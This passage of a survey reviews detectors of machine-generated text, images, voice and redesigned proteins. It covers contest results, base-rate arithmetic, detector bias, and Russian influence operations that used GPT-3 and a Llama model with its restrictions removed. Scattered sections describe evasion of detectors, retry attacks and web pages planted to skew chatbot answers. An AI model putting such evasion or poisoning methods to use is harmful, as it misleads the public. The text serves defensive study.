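A European pair of research groups, PAN and ELOQUENT, has run a similar contest every year since 2024. PAN's participants build detectors, and ELOQUENT's participants generate text meant to evade them. The 2024 task was easy because each detector received one human and one machine text and only had to identify which was which. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 detectors were submitted and tested on 70 variants of the test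 set. The strongest detectors performed well across these variants.

In 2025 the detectors had to judge single texts, as Grover did in its unpaired test. Five ELOQUENT teams submitted ten sets of machine text. PAN ranked the 24 detectors by the mean of five scores: AUROC, F1, 1 minus the Brier score, a form of accuracy that allows a detector to abstain, and a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false accusations. The winner, built from an open model with 14 billion parameters, had a mean of 0.989. It missed 1.8% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. The second-placed detector scored 0.929, and the last scored 0.751.

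The ELOQUENT teams' results varied as widely. The average detector missed 62.5% of the texts in the most successful set and 8% of those in the least successful, although each set had only about 22 texts. The organisers also altered some machine texts themselves. The winning detector missed 42% of the texts altered in one way and was unaffected by the other changes. But the texts altered in that way were often of such poor quality that Bevendorff and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

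PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* announced a harder task, in which the generators had been told to imitate particular human authors and the test would include unannounced models. Thorat came second with a mean of 0.974, so the best detectors still worked well despite the imitation. Condrey's detector came seventh with a mean of 0.887. Its AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.979 on the 2025 test. Familiarity may explain part of that gap, since PAN had reused some 2025 news texts in the 2026 training data.

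The best detectors in these contests caught most generators, but many detectors missed text from the best generators. The contests do not measure the advantage an adversary gains by finding out which detector a platform uses. PAN's detectors ran in sealed programs, and the generated texts could not be revised in response to the verdicts. In the three-round contest by Ren and colleagues, which let the attacker keep trying, the attacker succeeded every time.

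In its *GenAI* plans for 2026, NIST adds believability, which the earlier contests did not measure. Detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe a text's main message, and generators get credit for being believable as well as for escaping detection. A third group of teams writes the instructions for the generators, including some intended to produce misleading stories. NIST scheduled a trial run for September and October 2026 but has not yet set dates for the two main phases.

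### What a flag means when machine text is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-made. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 590 articles, of which only about 16% are machine-made.

In general, if b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged items that really are machine-made is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

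The table applies this to several detectors, again with 100 machine-made articles among 10,000. The error rates for the PAN detectors are averages over the parts of the 2025 test.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Machine articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The same with fewer false positives | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
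| OpenAI's classifier of 2023 | 26% | 9% | 26 | 891 | 3% |
| PAN 2025, first place | 98.2% | 0.6% | 98 | 59 | 62% |
| PAN 2025, third place | 88.0% | 0.5% | 88 | 50 | 64% |
| PAN 2025, word-counting baseline | 90.7% | 10.6% | 91 | 1,049 | 8% |

If 1% of articles are machine-generated, cutting a detector's false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the share of its flags that are correct from 16% to 91%. The same change raises accuracy on a balanced test only from 95% to 97.5%. At the same 1% rate, about 97% of the articles flagged by OpenAI's classifier would have been human-written, though its error rates come from a deliberately difficult test.

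The PAN rows show that a ranking can hide this difference. The third-placed detector and the word-counting baseline had nearly the same mean score, 0.928 and 0.922. On a platform where machine text is rare, about two in three of the detector's flags would be right, compared with about one in 12 of the baseline's.

The shortcut is to divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. With a base rate of 1%, there are 99 human articles for each machine-made one, so this ratio must exceed 99 for most flags to be correct. The ratio is 19 for the first detector in the table, 950 for the second and about 3 for OpenAI's.

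Contests often have the opposite imbalance, with more machine text than human text. In NIST's last round, 1,503 summaries were machine-made and 180 were human. If the detector that catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text had taken part, more than 99% of its flags would have been correct. About 70% of PAN's 2025 test texts were also machine-made, so a detector that flagged every human text could still come 21st out of 24, ahead of an established method that wrongly flagged 26% of them. The detector that flagged every human text had an AUROC of 0.864, which shows that it ranked the texts reasonably well and that the fault was in the threshold it was submitted with.

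The base rate also varies by time and place. If half of the articles on a site are machine-made, 95% of the first detector's flags are correct. A detector that is useless for finding rare propaganda in a newspaper's archive may work well on a website that attracts a lot of machine text.

### Whose writing detectors wrongly flag

A missed article and a false accusation rarely do the same amount of harm. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a miss, flagging an article does more good than harm only when the article is at least 95% likely to be machine-made. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that catches 95% of machine-made articles would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% for 95% of its flags to be correct. Even for the second detector in the table, the share of correct flags is below 95%.

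An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between writers. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-made. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

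Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity. Many early detectors treated predictable text as machine-made, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler constructions, which are easier for a language model to predict. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because ChatGPT really had edited those essays. The sample was small, but a rate of 61% is far too high to be due to chance.

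Detectors can avoid this bias against non-native English writers. In *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test that many non-native speakers take. The detectors were nearly perfect and showed no bias against those writers, probably because the human examples included plenty of non-native English. This result is more reassuring for an examination board, which has thousands of essays by the people it will judge, than for a platform whose users write in ways the detector's training data did not cover. OpenAI warned that its own classifier was significantly worse outside English.

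The 2025 PAN contest gives some evidence about other kinds of writing. Detectors mostly recognised texts as human even when volunteers had tried to disguise their personal style, so unusual writing is not enough to make a text seem machine-generated. Among the 22 human texts in the ELOQUENT part, detectors had the most trouble with an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models. Two texts out of 22 can account for at most 9 points of the 15% average false positive rate on that part, and one detector flagged every human text, so Bevendorff and colleagues are wrong to attribute the whole rate to these two. But the treaty does fit the pattern in Liang's study, because legal language is formulaic and therefore predictable.

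A low overall false positive rate can hide such a bias. Suppose everyone writes equally often, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of texts by one tenth of writers and 0.1% of texts by everyone else. Its overall false positive rate is 0.59%, about the same as that of the 2025 PAN winner, but that tenth of writers receives 85% of the false accusations.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would report the generator's model, sampling method, text length and cost per usable text, including discarded attempts. It would also test whether readers believe the texts, since a generator can evade detection by producing text that no reader would believe. For the detector, it would report the number of examples available from that generator, the time since the generator's release, and the cost of checking everything on a platform, including human review of flagged items.

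A good comparison of generation and detection would include which side had the last chance to adapt. A detector has an easier task when it is tested on texts produced before it existed than when an opponent can study its verdicts and try again. If either side entered several versions, the comparison would include results for all of them, or for one chosen before the final test.

The evaluation would report the share of machine text caught at a fixed, low false positive rate, and the share of flags that are correct at several plausible base rates, instead of accuracy. Confirming a low false positive rate takes many human texts. If a detector flags none of n human texts, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Flagging none of NIST's 180 human summaries would show only that the rate is below about 1.7%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts, and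 another 3,000 for each group of writers that the detector might treat differently.

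## What detection achieves against false news in practice

Researchers who test a detector in a laboratory know whether a person or a machine wrote each article. Nobody has that information for real news sites, so anyone who runs a detector there has to estimate its errors another way. Even a detector that finds most machine-written articles may do little to reduce deception if those articles are accurate or have hardly any readers.

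### Machine-written articles on real news sites

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, looked for machine-generated text in 15.46 million English articles published between January 2022 and May 2023 by 2,015 mainstream news sites and 1,059 sites that other researchers had labelled unreliable. OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector caught about one in a thousand articles that ChatGPT had rewritten, so Hanley and Durumeric trained their own detector on articles generated by 19 models, including Grover.

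At the usual threshold, the new detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of a set of human-written articles from 2015 as machine-generated. With the threshold raised so that it flagged only about 1% of them, it caught only 64% of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the average share of articles flagged rose from 0.39% to 2.22% on unreliable sites and from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream ones.

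Taken alone, these levels mean little, because a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1% of articles even if people had written them all. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* recommends treating a detector's output as a noisy measurement and correcting it for known errors. The standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

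If the error rates stay the same, false positives cancel out when one month's flagged share is subtracted from another's, so the rise in that share is better evidence than its level. On unreliable sites the flagged share rose by 1.83 points. The share of articles that were machine-written therefore rose by about 1.9 points if the detector caught 97% of them, as it did on the main test sets, or about 2.9 points if it caught 64%.

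Hanley and Durumeric also searched for phrases that ChatGPT produces when it cannot do a task, such as "as an AI language model". They found almost none in early 2022 and nearly six articles a day by the end of April 2023. This search needs no detector, but it probably counted some stories about ChatGPT that quoted these phrases, since Forbes and The Register, a technology news site, were among the sites with the most matches. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, the detector already flagged 16% of articles in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper may have used automatic writing or translation, or the detector may have mistaken the English of second-language writers for machine-generated text.

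By 2025, machine-written text was common in American newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 online articles published that summer by 1,528 newspapers. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles machine-written and another 3.9% partly machine-written. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven authors had disclosed any use of AI.

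Some of the team work at Pangram Labs, so the error checks matter. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false positives, but the opinion pieces came from three national newspapers, and the rate for local news could be higher. The team also ran GPTZero, which gave the same label to 98.4% of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 78.4% of 500 that it had labelled machine-written. If GPTZero were right about every disagreement, and these rates held for the whole collection, the machine-written share would be about 8.6% instead of 9.1%. The estimate is therefore fairly robust, though it leaves out any machine-written text that both detectors miss.

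Later figures are less firm. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) applied a classifier to articles from three Turkish outlets and found that ChatGPT had rewritten about 2.5% of them between 2023 and January 2026. A share that small is informative only if the classifier's false positive rate is much lower. In the United States, Pangram flagged 188 of 1,000 news and opinion articles that Desai and colleagues took from two days in November 2026. That is twice the 2025 share, but the researchers used the articles to compare detectors, and a different mix of newspapers could explain part of the increase.

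### From machine-written to false

Russell and colleagues also looked for invented or incorrect claims in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human. They found such claims in 41 of the articles labelled machine-written and five of those labelled human. A flag from Pangram is therefore some evidence that an article in an American newspaper is inaccurate.

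Blocking machine-written articles would still be a poor way to filter out false news. Of every 1,000 articles in the collection, about 52 were fully machine-written and 909 were human-written. At the error rates the checkers found, 21 of the machine-written articles and about 45 of the human ones would contain an invented or incorrect claim. Leaving out the mixed articles, a platform that blocked all the machine-written ones would remove about a third of the inaccurate articles, along with 31 in which the checkers would have found nothing wrong. The typical faults were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates, which a careless newsroom produces, and Russell and colleagues accuse nobody of deception.

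The link between machine authorship and error also depends on who uses the machine. When Schuster and colleagues had Grover write both the true and the false answers, its detector could not separate them reliably. In their test with reversed statements, reversing more statements in each article improved detection only somewhat, and accuracy was still 65% with ten reversals. A volunteer who judged the articles with two reversals, with every negation highlighted, accepted 41% of the altered ones as genuine. In most of the volunteer's mistakes, the change had altered the meaning, so careful reading alone is also an unreliable defence.

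Schuster and colleagues granted that authorship can still help expose a malicious writer or outlet, given enough examples. The detector could spot a single machine-written sentence in a long article after training on that attacker's work, but without this training it caught only 1% of such articles.

Several flagged articles can raise suspicion about a whole publication, just as several flags can about an account. Russell and colleagues came across an outlet called Argonaut whose articles were all machine-written and whose reporters left no trace elsewhere online. But Schuster and colleagues warned that machine-written text is weaker grounds for suspicion when honest writers use the same models, and by 2025 many did. Pangram found machine text in more than 15% of articles at two newspaper chains, and in 81% of the weather reports at Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for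 weather. Argonaut stood out because its articles were flagged and its staff were invented. A detector can shortlist such sites, but someone has to investigate them.

### How propagandists have used language models

The Grover team imagined an adversary who generates a false article from a headline and tries to get it past a platform's detector, but the best-documented real operation used its model mainly for other tasks.

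DCWeekly posed as an American news site, with fictional journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November of that year. Until 20 September, the site copied stories from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit almost word for word. It then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, with instructions about which side to favour. The operators also had a model score stories for importance, presumably to help choose among them.

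Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, although Wack and colleagues cannot rule out another cause. They also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The test used only ten articles from each period, but there was no sign that the model made the propaganda more persuasive.

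The rewritten articles probably served mostly as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories that the operators placed among them, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media. A detector of machine-generated text would mostly have flagged slanted versions of real news, and it could easily have missed an invented story that a person wrote.

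The network behind DCWeekly kept growing. The security company Recorded Future calls it CopyCop, and others call it Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve more sites with over 19,000 articles, many apparently rewritten by OpenAI models. The articles that attracted attention were from a smaller set written by people. One post sharing a false story about Zelensky buying King Charles's former house got more than 250,000 views within a day.

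The operators later changed models. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the network set up more than 300 sites in 2025 and was probably running a version of Meta's Llama 3, with the restrictions removed, on its own servers. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, had complained that Western models were biased against the Russian view. Zellers had expected serious adversaries to train a model larger than Grover, but this network used a commercial model and then a small one that anyone could download.

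People and machines do not strictly divide the work of detecting false news. In June 2025 one CopyCop site published an "exclusive" about planned Russian strikes on Ukraine that ended with notes left by a language model. A text detector might well have caught that article.

A text detector would be less useful against another common tactic, the impersonation of real news outlets. Grover could write an article in the style of *Wired*, and Schuster and colleagues thought style-based detectors could help against such imitations. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) reports a count of fakes from March 2023 to September 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. But the fakes it describes rely on broadcasters' logos and graphics, and sometimes on a reporter's cloned voice, so there is little text for a detector to analyze.

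Other propagandists do not hide their use of AI. In an interview study also called *Generative Propaganda*, campaign creators in India often made it obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. They wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them. The audience would learn nothing new from being told that a machine made such material.

### What gave the operations away

Without using a detector, Wack and colleagues dated DCWeekly's switch to AI. They could find the source of any article published before September 2023 by searching for its wording. Searches for the wording of later articles found nothing, but those articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere the same day. Some also contained notes from the model, and one named GPT-3.

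Recorded Future linked the CopyCop sites through the security certificates, page designs, hosting and visitor-counting tool they shared. It found that more than 90 articles on one site contained the same instruction telling the model to take a conservative line against the French government. It also traced groups of registrations for the French sites of 2025 to at least 43 throwaway email addresses. Evidence about who paid came from hackers, who published data from Dougan's devices in November 2026. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm funding by a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

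A text detector could have helped these investigations, particularly once rewriting meant that investigators could no longer find DCWeekly's sources by searching for their wording. But detecting machine text does not show whether two sites are connected or who owns them. Machine text alone also would not have made a site suspicious by 2026, when Pangram was flagging almost a fifth of the American articles in Desai and colleagues' sample.

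These cases may also make the other methods look more effective than they are, because an operation that leaves no notes and shares no servers is less likely to be documented. Recorded Future thinks removing a model's restrictions can make it follow instructions less reliably, which would explain some of the leftover notes. If operators get better models or check their articles more carefully, those clues will become rarer and detectors more valuable.

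A model's provider can also act, because it sees its customers' accounts and requests. OpenAI disrupted four China-linked operations that had used ChatGPT between March and June 2025, according to The Diplomat (2025). It could not do the same to a network that runs Llama on its own servers. Outside investigators have to find such a network, and in the United States they have lost some of their government partners. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports cuts to the offices at the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with companies.

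### Whether cheaper writing means more deception

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that concern about machine-generated fake news is overblown, because demand limits the spread of false news far more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and free before language models, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of the material. Everyone has the same access to it, so what distinguishes this group is strong partisanship and distrust of institutions. Conspiracy theories are also available everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

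Simon and colleagues make a similar argument about quality. People get most of their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so even if false stories generally improved, few people would see them. For AI to tip the balance toward misinformation, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. On this view, the main obstacle is reaching people. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

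Much of the later evidence supports them. Of 35 American-themed sites that CopyCop registered in January 2025, only six had carried its original stories or been mentioned on social media when Recorded Future reported in September. Recorded Future had also found in its June 2024 update, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, that the network's machine-written content got little circulation on social media. In Hanley and Durumeric's study, the share of flagged articles grew most on the least popular unreliable sites, those outside the ten million most visited.

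One reply is that writing used to be expensive. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to produce almost 1,000 items a week. DCWeekly averaged about 650 articles a week on a single site. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the agency's staff also created personas and ran pages and groups, while DCWeekly reworked other people's news and had previously copied it for almost nothing. Lower costs let more companies sell propaganda services, as an investigator at the firm Alethea told Axios, but those companies still compete for the same readers.

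A better reply may be that the backdrop articles can lend credibility to an invented story even if nobody reads them. But Wack and colleagues found that readers trusted DCWeekly as much when it copied articles as when it rewrote them, so this may not require a language model. Repetition may also help, because people are more inclined to believe a claim they have met before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the concern that a model could strengthen campaigns that repeat one message across many accounts.

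The strongest reply to Simon and colleagues is that they did not consider chatbots. They wrote that information has no effect until people see it, and that people's attention is finite. But chatbots now search the web and pass on what they find, so a page with no human visitors can still influence an answer. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to influence search results and chatbots. Low writing costs matter much more to a plan like that than to one that depends on winning human readers.

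There is some evidence that the approach can work. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. Each model gave 128 answers on contested topics, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites. GDI chose subjects on which the models had few other sources, so the figure does not apply to ordinary questions. It also does not show how many people ask about such subjects or whether they believe the answers.

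A chatbot developer could use a detector to exclude machine-written pages, but would lose much harmless material. Studies cited in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimate that between about 35% and nearly half of English web pages are machine-written or machine-assisted. The detector would also miss human-written propaganda. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, based on evidence that a hostile state controls them. Someone would have to compile that evidence site by site, as Recorded Future did for CopyCop.

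## Detectors built with image, voice, protein and chatbot models

Text detectors don't work on pictures or cloned voices, so some developers of image and voice generators have built their own detectors or given outside researchers early access to the generator's output. Classifiers also run at companies that make DNA to order and on chatbot servers, where someone can still stop a dangerous result.

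### StyleGAN3 and early access for outside detectors

NVIDIA developed the image generator StyleGAN3 in 2021. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. One produces images, and the other, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real photographs. A GAN therefore includes a classifier for its own output, but usually a poor one, because the generator was trained to fool it. A useful detector has to pick up traces that the discriminator missed.

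NVIDIA left outside specialists to build the detectors. *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* (Luebke, 2021) describes how the company gave forensic research groups a test set of StyleGAN3 images and 27,000 real ones before it published the generator's code. The real images were unpublished, so no outside detector could have trained on them. They came from the same collection as the 70,000 published images that the generator had learned from, which made it harder for a detector to succeed by noticing different subjects in the real and generated pictures. The project was part of Semantic Forensics, a program of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

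According to Luebke, building a detector for a generator whose code is known is fairly easy, while building one that works on new generators is harder but more useful. StyleGAN3 was a good test because a detector that relied on a certain flaw of earlier GANs would have failed on it. That flaw, which StyleGAN3 removed, was a kind of corruption that often shows when images are rotated or scaled.

One detector, GAN-Scanner, identified StyleGAN3 images with up to 95% accuracy without having trained on any. Another, from the Politecnico di Milano, reached an AUROC of 0.999. That score guarantees that the detector catches at least 90% of generated images at a false positive rate of 1%, but it guarantees no minimum detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A platform that checks millions of ordinary photographs would need a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

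NVIDIA then published the code with links to the detection results. It presented early access as a service to forensic research, not as a test the generator had to pass. NVIDIA's model card for StyleGAN3 lists its potential risks as "None Known". Early access gave the forensic groups time to find out which detectors worked before anyone else could run the generator.

### OpenAI's detector for DALL·E 3

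OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in September 2023 and announced a detector for it on 19 October. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with guidelines on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) says it chose a detector because provenance data is easily lost when people copy an image, and because it thought a motivated adversary could defeat the watermarks of the time. In early internal tests, the detector was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression.

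OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (May 2024) reported that an early version of a detector for DALL·E 3 images caught about 98% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images made without AI. The detector also flagged between 5% and 10% of images from other companies' generators.

OpenAI built the detector to recognise only DALL·E 3 images, so a flag on another generator's image is a false attribution. The detector flagged such images at least ten times as often as images made without AI. Anyone using it to find AI images in general would miss 90% to 95% of those made by other companies' models.

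The mix of images on a platform determines how serious the false attributions are. Suppose that among a million images, 10,000 are by DALL·E 3, 90,000 are by other generators and 900,000 are ordinary photographs. The detector would flag 9,800 of the DALL·E 3 images, up to 4,500 photographs, and between 4,500 and 9,000 images by other generators, so about half of its flags would be correct. The detector would still be useful to a journalist who already has some reason to suspect DALL·E 3.

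Eight months after DALL·E 3's general release in ChatGPT, OpenAI invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to the detector, but did not open it to the public. The company was cautious because it feared that the detector would create false confidence. It had withdrawn its text classifier partly over the same worry, that people would base consequential decisions on the results despite the stated limitations. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting access left the public unable to check images, but hoped that the detector would at least show the company how people were misusing its generator. For everyone else, it began attaching provenance data to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024.

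### NeuralNews and mismatched captions

A detector that recognises only DALL·E 3 images is of little use when an adversary's generator is unknown. In *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020) looked for a sign of machine generation that would depend less on the generator. News articles usually come with photographs and captions, which a machine-written article may not match.

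NeuralNews is a collection of about 128,000 articles in four equal groups, which combine real or generated text with real or generated captions. To build it, researchers took New York Times articles from 2010 to 2018 and used Grover to write new versions, with the original headlines and text as context. They kept the original photographs because generated images were relatively easy to detect at the time. They expected adversaries to prefer generated text with real captions, and tested their detector on telling those articles from fully real ones.

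The detector, called DIDAN, works in four steps:

1. A BERT model converts the words of the article into lists of numbers, which DIDAN averages to represent the whole article.
2. An image model finds the objects in each photograph, and DIDAN measures how well each object matches each word of the caption.
3. DIDAN checks whether the caption names any person, place or organisation that also appears in the article.
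4. A small network combines these results into a score for how likely the article is to be genuine.

DIDAN's training examples included real articles paired with photographs and captions from other real articles. These mismatches are easy to produce and require no generator. The table gives the accuracy of DIDAN, trained in four different ways, on articles generated by the largest Grover model.

| Machine-written training articles | Mismatched real articles in training | Accuracy |
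|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 64.1% |
| Grover-Mega | No | 68.8% |
| Grover-Mega | Yes | 85.6% |
| Grover-Large | Yes | 77.6% |

Adding the mismatched articles raised DIDAN's accuracy by 17 points when it also trained on Grover-Mega's output. Without any machine-written examples in training, its accuracy was well above chance but too low for practical use. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 77.6% when the training and test articles came from different generators. The drop might be larger with an unrelated generator, since Grover-Large and Grover-Mega are very similar.

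DIDAN relied mainly on the captions. Its accuracy was still 81.9% without photographs but fell to 56.9% without captions. It succeeded on an article in which Grover gave a man who jumped out of an ambulance a different name from the one in the caption. It failed on an article about an attack on troops in Afghanistan, where the photograph showed American soldiers in a different Afghan province, so the text and image did not obviously conflict. Real newspapers also use loosely related pictures, such as a British flag beside a story about the prime minister, so a mismatch is weak evidence by itself.

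People did worse than DIDAN on the same kind of fake. When Tan and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge generated articles with real captions, 43% of the answers were correct, compared with 57% among workers who had first seen examples of mismatches. Tan and colleagues suggest that the approach might also expose false articles written by people, which would be an advantage over detectors of style. Because they used Grover, they did not have to decide whether to release a generator of their own.

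### Images and video from real use

Cozzolino, Nagano and colleagues warned in 2023 that image detectors usually achieved their excellent results under ideal conditions and rarely matched them in real-world use. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. The material came from 88 websites, in 52 languages.

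The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and detectors that the team trained further on the new material did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts. The drop in performance has several likely causes. Many older benchmarks consist of portraits of single faces, whereas misleading pictures online often show crowds, protests or disasters. The generators were also newer than those the detectors had trained on, and platforms compress uploads.

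The test provides little evidence about detectors built since then, but it shows why a high score on one generator's images, like OpenAI's 98%, cannot be assumed to hold for the mix of material a fact-checker receives.

### Voicebox, a detector that did not lead to release

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator. Meta trained it to fill in a missing stretch of a recording from the surrounding sound and a transcript. As a result, it can read a text aloud in a person's voice from a sample of only two seconds, or replace a few words in the middle of a real recording.

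*Voicebox* (2023) describes a detector that Meta's researchers trained alongside their speech generator of the same name. They took a 100-hour sample of the English recordings used to train the generator, removed 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds in each recording, and had Voicebox fill the gaps. The detector, a small neural network, learned to tell these versions from the originals. It scores short overlapping windows of a recording and averages the scores. The final test used recordings from a separate collection of audiobooks.

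The detector was right 100% of the time, however much of the speech Voicebox had replaced. Voicebox produces a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and a separate program called a vocoder converts the chart into sound. But the conversion leaves its own traces, and the team suspected that the detector was mostly recognising those. They therefore ran real recordings through the same vocoder and tested whether a detector could tell these from Voicebox's speech.

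| Speech replaced by Voicebox | Accuracy against original recordings | Accuracy against real speech from the vocoder | Voicebox recordings caught in the vocoder test | Real recordings wrongly flagged in the vocoder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% | 94% | 13% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% | 83% | 21% |
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% | 68% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the team's published precision and recall, assuming that half of the test recordings were real. Even in the easiest case, the detector would wrongly flag one in eight real recordings once it could no longer use traces of the vocoder to tell real from generated speech. Accuracy was lowest for recordings in which Voicebox had replaced the least speech. The team attributed this to averaging across windows, because most windows in such a recording contain only real speech. This is an important weakness, since changing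 a few words in a genuine recording is an obvious way to misrepresent what somebody said.

Real speech often goes through software that leaves traces, for instance when someone cleans up an old or noisy recording. *What Counts as Real?*, a study of speech restoration and voice conversion, found that voice detectors consistently mistake this harmless processing for fakery. It proposes training detectors to sort recordings into four classes instead of two. A detector trained this way correctly accepted 94.7% of genuine recordings in one benchmark.

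The published results for Meta's detector cover only speech generated by Voicebox, so they don't show how well it would work on other companies' voices. Meta nevertheless called it "highly effective" and presented it as a way to reduce future risks. It still withheld Voicebox and its code because of the potential for misuse, and published only audio samples and the paper. The paper describes the detector in enough detail for others to build something similar, but they could not produce the training examples without Voicebox.

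Meta did not explain why the detector was not enough. One plausible reason is that someone can use a cloned voice to deceive a relative or a bank over the phone, where nobody is running a detector. A fake article has to spread through platforms that could check it.

Meta (2023) offered the public an interactive demonstration of Audiobox, Voicebox's successor, and invited researchers to apply for grants to study the model's safety. The demonstration was no longer available by February 2026. OpenAI's voice generator, Voice Engine, was available only in a limited preview in May 2024 and put a watermark in its audio.

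### Screening DNA orders for redesigned proteins

Protein design software can propose new versions of a natural protein, much as a language model can rephrase a sentence. This is useful in medicine, but someone could also use it to redesign a toxin. To make the protein, most people would order the matching DNA from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A redesigned toxin may work like the original but have a very different sequence, so the software could miss it.

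*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, tested whether the industry's screening tools could detect proteins of concern that had been redesigned with freely available software. The team produced the variants entirely on computers and ran the matching sequences through the tools, and thousands of variants got through. Some tools did much better than others, but not all could detect the redesigned sequences reliably.

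The team then worked with the makers of the tools on improvements, which they called patches. In an earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann and colleagues report that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the natural protein. Because this is an average across several tools, an individual tool may miss more than about 3%. The team also relied on computer predictions to judge which variants would work, so the 97% is only as reliable as those predictions.

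Unlike the other detectors in this section, screening software looks for dangerous proteins, whether a person or a machine designed them. Most machine-designed proteins are harmless, and a toxin is dangerous whoever designed it. Screening therefore avoids the confusion between "machine-made" and "false" that affected the Grover experiments. A design must also normally go through screening before anyone makes the protein, whereas a fake article can reach readers without going through any detector.

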